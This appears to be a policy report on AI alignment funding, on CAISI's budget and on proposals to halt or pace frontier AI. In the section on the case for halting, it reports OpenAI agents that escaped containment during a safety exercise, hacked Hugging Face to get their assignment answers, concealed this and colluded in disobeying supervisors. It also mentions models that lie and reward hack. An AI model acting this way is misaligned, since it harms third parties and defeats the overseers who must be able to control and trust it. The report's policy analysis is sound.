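The Stanford project is most directly relevant to the problem that training can't distinguish a model whose goal is to help from one whose goal is to get high ratings. The method is far from finished, because the researchers still have to test it at a meaningful scale and then find out whether predictable training gives them any practical control.

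The field is so small that funders, advisers and recipients overlap. The Alignment Project lists Bengio as an expert adviser, and his nonprofit received a grant. Two of the project's backers, OpenAI and Anthropic, build the systems that the research is supposed to make safe. These overlaps are a reason to publish how reviewers handle conflicts of interest, but excluding everyone with a connection would leave out many of the people who know the subject best.

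The fund's future is a bigger concern. When the institute announced the grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. The Alignment Project now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A one-off round can pay for experiments, but it gives young mathematicians little reason to move into alignment research.

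### The American testing centre

The main American government body for AI safety is a small testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most proposals still use the name CAISI.

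In Carlsmith's terms, the Alignment Project pays for safety progress, while CAISI mainly does risk evaluation, which can identify dangerous models but not how to build safe ones.

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ. That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The White House has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's total budget from about $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added.

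CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations. In June, Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) announced a letter about this to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the same two men.

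Critics worry that the administration might soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders can't judge who is right if the centre publishes nothing.

A House bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously on June 25, 2026 would give CAISI a basis in law. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have CAISI test AI systems for threats to national and economic security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. CAISI would also study foreign models and help NIST write voluntary standards. Companies could choose whether to take part, and no government could use what they shared to regulate the related activity. The director would decide whether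 to publish evaluations, so the bill wouldn't end the silence that Budd complained about.

The bill doesn't mention alignment, and it mentions interpretability and robustness only once, in a list of subjects for voluntary standards. It would authorise up to $20 million a year through fiscal 2032 but wouldn't itself provide the money. CAISI could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, but their pay couldn't exceed the vice president's, which is far below what a leading AI company can pay.

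The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient". According to Roll Call, he proposed raising it to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also wrote a broader draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it too includes $100 million a year, and Cybersecurity Dive gives the total as $300 million over three years. The draft would override many state AI laws, so safety advocates who might otherwise have welcomed the money objected. By mid-September, Congress was stuck, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), and some House Democrats were asking the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

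### Plans for a bigger centre

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* is the most detailed plan for a national centre. It would expand CAISI into "CAISI+", which would evaluate frontier models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour like deception and power-seeking, and warn the president directly in an emergency. CAISI+ would also carry out and fund research on alignment, control and security, which makes the plan much closer to a national alignment mission than the House bill is.

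The federation estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would also need a computing cluster secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign governments, because some tests require a model's parameters, which would be worth stealing. The federation cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with 200,000 in one xAI training cluster. That may be too few for alignment research, which can involve training several versions of a model to see which method works. This takes much more computing than checking a finished model.

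The plan is a policy memo by one part-time fellow, so its cost estimates are rough, but it still shows how much of a programme doesn't depend on money. The centre might need legal powers to demand access to models or reports of incidents, and the federation recommends that the White House first find out what existing law allows. The plan would also give the centre's director a formal right to advise the president and call emergency meetings of national security officials. CAISI staff now report informally to the White House, which gives them some of the same access but no legal right to it.

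IFP proposes at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184 for CAISI. It cites a similar range, $50–100 million, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. IFP says that managing a response to automated AI research would probably take much more than its proposed minimum.

The recommendation on CAISI is one of 23 in the IFP plan. Most of the others concern transparency, verification, chips, or society's ability to withstand attacks. For verification, IFP estimates that a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, since a single rack of the newest hardware can cost more than $3 million. It also recommends $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens. The plan supports alignment directly through contracts with AI companies, which could include the computing subsidies. IFP doesn't estimate what those would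 cost, and they could easily become the largest item if the government tried to match what companies spend on capabilities.

### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration has recognised part of the alignment problem under other names. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output, which makes the model hard to rely on in defence. The plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also recommended giving these subjects priority in the next national AI research strategy and holding a hackathon to find weaknesses in AI systems. The plan didn't set a budget for these proposals.

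The plan later influenced CAISI's budget, but in support of different goals. In June 2026, Gates and Szakal cited it as the basis for expanding CAISI to promote faster innovation, global adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors, along with security testing. They didn't list interpretability or robustness. A month earlier, Frazier and Rozenshtein had written that the labs' work on understanding AI was disjointed and that university and nonprofit researchers had too little support. They noted that a national commission had called for $32 billion in non-defence AI research by fiscal 2026, and that the government had reached about a tenth of that.

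The US government's Genesis Mission is a large AI programme, but its purpose is to use AI in science. The White House announced it in November 2025 and gave it a budget in July 2026, when Kratsios told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will go to research awards, specialised datasets and facilities. Some projects might produce knowledge that helps alignment researchers, but the programme could meet all its goals without making any model safer.

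It also shows how a government might pay for an alignment mission. The $5 billion will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research spending is due to fall in 2027. At the same hearing, members of Congress questioned Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed National Science Foundation grants and about a proposed rule that would let political appointees choose which projects to fund. An alignment mission funded this way could take money from the mathematicians and computer scientists it is meant to recruit. Political control of grants would be a particular problem for alignment because the most useful result might be that a favoured company's model is unsafe.

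### How the sums compare

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $30 billion in today's dollars. Chessen and Martell calculate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year now. This second figure is annual, and it is much larger because the economy has grown far more than prices have. The inflation-adjusted figure is a better measure of what the project bought, while the share of GDP is a better measure of how much effort the country made.

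Private spending has no agreed total, but capital spending gives an idea of the scale. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors to expect more than $600 billion in combined capital spending that year, mostly for data centres and chips.

| Spending or proposal | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million a year | Testing and standards |
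| House bill on CAISI | $20 million a year, authorised only | Testing and standards |
| White House request for CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $28 million a year | Testing, adoption and competition with China |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million in total (roughly $35 million) | Alignment research |
| IFP proposal for CAISI | At least $84 million a year | Testing, advice and work with companies |
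| Federation of American Scientists proposal | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Testing, emergency warnings and alignment research |
| Genesis Mission | $5 billion | AI for science |
| Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation | Roughly $30 billion in total | The atomic bomb |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, at the same share of GDP | $100 billion a year | One national project |
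| Capital spending by four technology companies, 2026 | More than $600 billion | Mostly data centres and chips |

The four companies take about half an hour to spend as much as the Alignment Project's whole first round. One year of spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would fund CAISI at its present size for 10,000 years. Even the IFP proposal comes to less than a thousandth of that annual sum.

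These ratios don't show that alignment needs $100 billion a year. The Alignment Project's average grant was about £450,000, so funding all 101 shortlisted proposals at that rate would have cost only £18 million more. Funding all 800 or so applications would have cost about £360 million. Larger, longer grants would attract bigger proposals, but small research grants alone are unlikely to use up anything like Apollo's budget. A mission that size would have to spend most of its money on computing power, secure buildings and engineers, all of which AI companies are also trying to secure.

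## The case for halting, and how a halt would work

A national alignment mission is a bet that researchers can solve alignment in the time they have. People who want a halt think the bet would probably fail, and that nobody could recover from losing it. Their argument has four steps:

1. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.
2. Nobody is on track to align one before somebody can build it.
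3. There may be no second try.
4. So building must stop until people can do it safely.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defend this argument and draft the articles of a treaty based on it.

### How likely extinction has to be

A superintelligent AI might kill people on purpose, for example to stop them from building a rival AI. It might also kill them as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't depend on human survival. MIRI's leaders think humanity would go extinct if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's.

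Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, which they say many experts accept, justifies a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from the top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Governments strictly regulate the nuclear industry to prevent disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

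Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from records of how often pumps and valves fail. The AI figures are guesses made without such records, and they could be much too high or too low. But it would be odd to take a danger less seriously because nobody can measure it. The argument is weaker when it moves from the risk to the remedy, because a 10% risk justifies a halt only if the halt would reduce that risk by enough to be worth what people give up.

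### Why supporters think alignment is not on track

Scher and colleagues point out that developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to block. Models also lie to users and "reward hack", meaning they get a high score in a way nobody intended.

In a worse example from summer 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

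Cheating on a test, as these agents did, is very different from trying to take over the world, but the episode is good evidence that developers can't yet rely on a model to follow instructions it has understood. It is weaker evidence about whether they could fix this in time. Supporters of a mission accept most of the same facts and conclude that the field needs more money. In principle, a successful mission could make the second step of the argument false, so the two sides disagree mainly about how hard the problem is and how long researchers have to solve it.

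Scher and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that having AI systems do alignment research would speed it up. The first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and building better ones means taking more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. The early systems may also be misaligned, in which case people would need some way to get honest work out of them. The first reason looks weaker than it did in 2025, now that automated AI research is well under way, but the second is as strong as it was then.

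### Why there may be no second try

The main reason to halt early is that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems too capable for people to correct, so people might be unable to recover from the first serious failure. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a developer could build a dangerous model without knowing it. Once such a model exists, a ban on training new ones is no longer enough, because authorities also have to control what every copy of it does. A later halt would also be harder to verify, because companies keep installing chips.

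Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti argues that one brilliant solution wouldn't be enough, because another company or country could still rush ahead without using it. This is a problem for any mission that has no power over developers.

The third step also makes it harder to end a halt. If success on weaker systems is no evidence about superintelligence, another twenty years of testing weaker systems won't help. Supporters who want a halt that can end need the more moderate claim that work on weaker systems provides some evidence, but researchers can't gather and understand enough of it at the present pace.

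### Supporters with other worries

Many people who want a halt are mainly worried about harms other than extinction. In its announcement of the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute listed job losses, lost civil liberties, and threats to national security and human dignity alongside extinction. Sanders has talked about a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and threats to democracy and the financial system. A halt would also delay AI-designed weapons and an arms race between great powers.

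These reasons all support a halt, but they imply different conditions for ending it. An alignment breakthrough would address the fear of losing control, but not the fear of mass unemployment. It could even heighten concern about concentrated power, since an obedient superintelligence would be an extraordinary asset to whoever controlled it. Scher and colleagues accept this and suggest that world leaders may want those problems solved too before they lift the restrictions. A broad coalition therefore makes a halt easier to start, but probably also makes it last longer.

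### The Statement on Superintelligence

The statement, a single sentence published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only once most scientists agreed that developers could build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

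The statement does call for a prohibition, so Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed it, was a bit generous in describing it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But he is right that it mostly moves the burden of proof. Developers would have to convince scientists that a system is safe, whereas critics now have to show that it is dangerous.

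The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how large a majority would count, or how to measure public support. It also has no method of enforcement. These gaps helped it attract such different signatories, but a government would have to fill them before turning it into law.

### ControlAI's conditional prohibition

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, with regulation and monitoring of its "precursors", such as computing power and the most capable existing models. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, argue that each country should ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it as much as anyone else. Precursors, however, are also useful for science, business and war, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself. Limits on precursors should therefore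 start only once enough countries have joined.

ControlAI opposes a ban on new American data centres. Sanders had proposed one in the U.S. Senate in *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Leahy and Alfour object that companies could build elsewhere, or spend the money on better algorithms to run in their existing data centres. They cite an estimate that GPT-2 may have cost $43,000 to train originally, and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Cheaper chips probably account for part of that fall, but the objection doesn't depend on how much. An American ban also wouldn't stop Chinese companies.

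ControlAI's plan is weakest in the period before the treaty starts. A national ban on superintelligence alone would leave companies free to train any model short of it, and nobody can say in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. In practice, a safe ban also has to limit precursors, but ControlAI wants to make those limits conditional on other countries.

Once a treaty was in force, members could respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and trade embargoes. Leahy and Alfour would apply some of these measures to countries that automate too much of their economy or let general-purpose AI into military command, which goes well beyond a ban on superintelligence. They also want recognition of a right to self-defence against any country that pursues superintelligence. An earlier plan that Miotti co-wrote, *A Narrow Path*, aimed to prevent superintelligence for two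 decades, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). Under the plan, governments would license AI development according to training compute, ban AI systems that improve themselves, and make developers justify the safety of their systems.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and unveiled the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.

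The bill would outlaw any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. One covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The other compares AI with people. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) says the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The difference matters because a ban on matching people would also cover AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

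Casar has also drawn attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The objection has force because Sanders's office promoted the bill with the story of the OpenAI agents, and a strict ban on AI that can deceive people would probably remove most leading models from the market. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. If officials would treat the whole list that way, the objection is much weaker.

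The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. This condition is administrative, so the pause could end quickly without any progress on alignment, or last for years if Congress refused to fund the department. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

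Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Sanders's office argues that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI have said they would stop development if a system became too dangerous to handle safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Some employees think the law should go further than these promises. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

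Unlike ControlAI's limits on precursors, the pause would not depend on other countries acting too, although the bill would direct the government to seek an international ban. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, object to pausing before other countries do. Company leaders have tended to support a pause only if others join. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support one if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

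| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence everywhere, with limits on precursors once enough countries join | No stated condition (an earlier plan aimed for 20 years) |
| Sanders bill: ban | Superintelligence in the United States | Nothing, unless Congress changes the law |
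| Sanders bill: pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | A staffed department with clear rules |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Confidence that alignment methods work, possibly after decades |

### How the draft treaty would work

The MIRI treaty is the most detailed of these proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. They would be the first members of its executive council, and each could veto decisions. A technical body would run inspections and update the rules. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

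**Registering the chips.** The treaty measures computing capacity in H100s, Nvidia chips that many companies use for AI. Any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips, and owners of small clusters could move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

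Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with around 10,000 or more H100 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Enforcing a limit of 16 chips therefore depends on each government honestly searching its own territory, using sales records and police powers, with foreign inspectors watching.

**Capping training.** The treaty sets limits on training compute:

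| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval from inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from special exceptions |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

A developer in the middle range would have to show inspectors the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order the training to stop if it saw worrying behaviour.

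The treaty's top limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold for Sanders's pause. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead and leave a wide margin.

The cluster size limit is chosen to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at about half their top speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they reach 10²² operations in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could run small experiments but could not practically train a prohibited model.

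Under a halt, declared data centres could keep running existing AI models, such as the current versions of ChatGPT. Inspectors would check that nobody was secretly training a new model by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning selected computations. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so connecting the chips with slow cables would be a simple safeguard. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

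The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs.

**Limiting research.** The most controversial part of the treaty is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they think compute limits can't last without them. They cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 10²³, and the undeclared cluster that needed two years could train it in under three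 months. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be enough to train it.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation on its own. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips and so escape the treaty's limits.

To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that larger training runs used methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

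**Countries that stay out.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before another country caught up. So the treaty also has to restrain AI development in countries that haven't signed it.

Members wouldn't sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-members. Non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, though the coalition could withdraw that access. Countries would have a reason to join, because members could own and use AI chips under inspection. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project in other ways, presumably including sabotage or military force. They wouldn't need to prove what the project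 was for, because under the treaty unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Alignment researchers could still do any training below 10²² operations that didn't involve forbidden research, and they could study existing models, including ones trained with far more computation than the new limits allow. The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations and for products like self-driving cars and medical technology. Some exceptions could go above 10²⁴ operations, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

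A government could run an alignment mission during the halt, but under two restrictions. Without an exception, researchers could test their methods only on models about as capable as those that existed when the halt began. They would also need permission to use many new training methods. An inspector would have had good reason to keep a method like RLHF off the approved list, because it made models much more capable. If alignment methods often make models more capable (a negative "alignment tax"), as Judd Rosenblatt argues, the treaty would obstruct a lot of alignment research.

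**Ending the halt.** The treaty has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a strong alignment field that has solved problems for years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and controls on misuse. After that, a single, internationally monitored project might proceed cautiously. They think even five years could reduce the risk substantially but want countries to prepare for decades, since leaders can shorten a long halt if alignment proves easier than expected. MIRI's leaders would rather nobody attempted alignment until there are people with enhanced intelligence, but the treaty doesn't require this.

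### What a halt needs

Barnett and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, write that any halt requires the ability to restrict some mix of training, post-training (further training that adapts an existing model), and inference (running a finished model). The right mix depends on how capable AI already is when the halt begins.

They list 35 measures that could provide these capacities and grade how ready the technology is. "High" means that there are no technical obstacles, "medium" that a measure needs significant work, and "low" that it doesn't even have a working prototype. Some examples:

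| Area | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips to declared sites | Chips that report their own location |
| Chip manufacturing | Detecting new factories, shutting factories down | Inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Monitoring computing | Compute limits, controls at data centres | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Monitoring by software, controls built into chips |
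| Monitoring developers | Outside evaluations, whistleblowers, espionage | Auditors inside companies | AI auditors |
| Preventing spread | Limiting the release of open models | Protecting models from theft | Models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |
| Research | Tracking key researchers | Defining and banning dangerous research | None |

Fifteen of the measures get the top grade, twelve the middle grade and eight the lowest. The grades are preliminary judgements by people who favour a halt, and they cover only technology, not whether voters or courts would accept a measure. Tracking researchers, for example, gets a "high" grade because governments know how to do it.

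Most of the five plans that Barnett and colleagues compare depend on at least one measure graded "low". A worldwide stop to the production of AI chips would avoid many of the difficulties. Chip factories are large, expensive and few, so rival countries could each check that the factories had shut down without understanding what any chip was computing. But the stop would work only if it came before the world had enough chips for superintelligence. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

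The MIRI treaty focuses on training. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much by themselves, so countries could safely keep running them. They warned that this would change once AI could automate a substantial part of AI research. A year later, Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. By their reasoning, countries that began a halt in late 2026 would have to supervise how people use existing models as well as stop the training of new ones. Companies already watch for users who ask for help with biological weapons, but nobody knows how reliably inspectors could detect forbidden AI research among the ordinary work that models do.

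## Paced development and conditional pauses

A treaty like MIRI's would stop nearly all work on more capable AI, while an alignment mission on its own would stop none of it. Several groups want a middle course that lets AI advance, but slowly enough, or with enough pauses, for alignment research to keep up. They disagree about how slow that is, and about what a careful company should do if its rivals won't slow down.

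### Plan A and its fallbacks

The most restrictive of these proposals, *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. *AI 2027* was a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is also a scenario, but the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down. Without that agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

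The plan, which the group calls Plan A, is essentially an arms control deal. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the two countries would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that each could take the time to become confident in its own systems without worrying that the other was cutting corners. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan but isn't a listed author, calls the joint regime its linchpin.

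AI development would continue under the deal, with companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence", according to the plan as quoted in Axios' *First look*. The two governments would ban runaway cycles in which AI systems improve one another faster than people can follow. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, economic growth would still roughly double every year, so Plan A is slow only compared with what its authors expect to happen without it.

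Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote Plan A with five others, told Axios that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. The weights, which are a model's parameters, would stay secret, presumably because anyone who had them could run the model or retrain it for another purpose. But sharing methods also helps weaker developers catch up. That may be acceptable under Plan A, which aims to spread power across more companies and countries. If the deal later collapsed, though, nobody would have much of a lead to use for safety work.

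Plan A would probably be harder to run than a halt. Inspectors enforcing a halt have to check that nobody trains a large model. Under Plan A, regulators would have to judge repeatedly whether the next model was safe enough to build, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. But alignment researchers would get steadily better models to study, and each country would have more to lose by withdrawing.

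In the scenario, candidates in the 2028 presidential election argue over five plans, which SmarterX summarises:

| Plan | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| S | Shut down development through a global moratorium |
| A | Agree a verified slowdown with other countries |
| B | Lead a coalition against China |
| C | "Burn the lead", with strong safety regulation |
| D | Race to superintelligence with light rules |

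To burn the lead is to spend it on alignment research instead of using it to get further ahead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's order of preference. The United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S, for which Lifland links to the treaty by Scher and colleagues. It should turn to Plan B only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens. Under Plan B, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

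The project's preferred route to a joint slowdown begins with America pausing alone. That is a gamble on the talks, since Chinese companies could catch up while America waited for a deal. Kokotajlo admits that the plan's audience is "probably not going to listen", but thinks it is still worth recommending what would actually be good.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it soon had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

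In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the signatories' request, which he reads as one to prepare mechanisms for later use. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least not one that nobody can turn off.

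The letter went to the government because companies have trouble doing this alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that lab leaders increasingly agreed that progress might have to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. A national rule solves this only within one country, so the signatories wanted an international effort.

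The request's vagueness helps it collect signatures, as it did for the 2023 statement on extinction. It can attract both people who want Plan A and people who want better monitoring and hope that nobody ever has to slow down.

### Amodei's laws and Anthropic's delay

Amodei went further than the letter that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that in six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

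Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment.

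His plan had three steps, which could overlap. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

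Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's essay gives some support to this objection, because he promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the terms, but it doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea.

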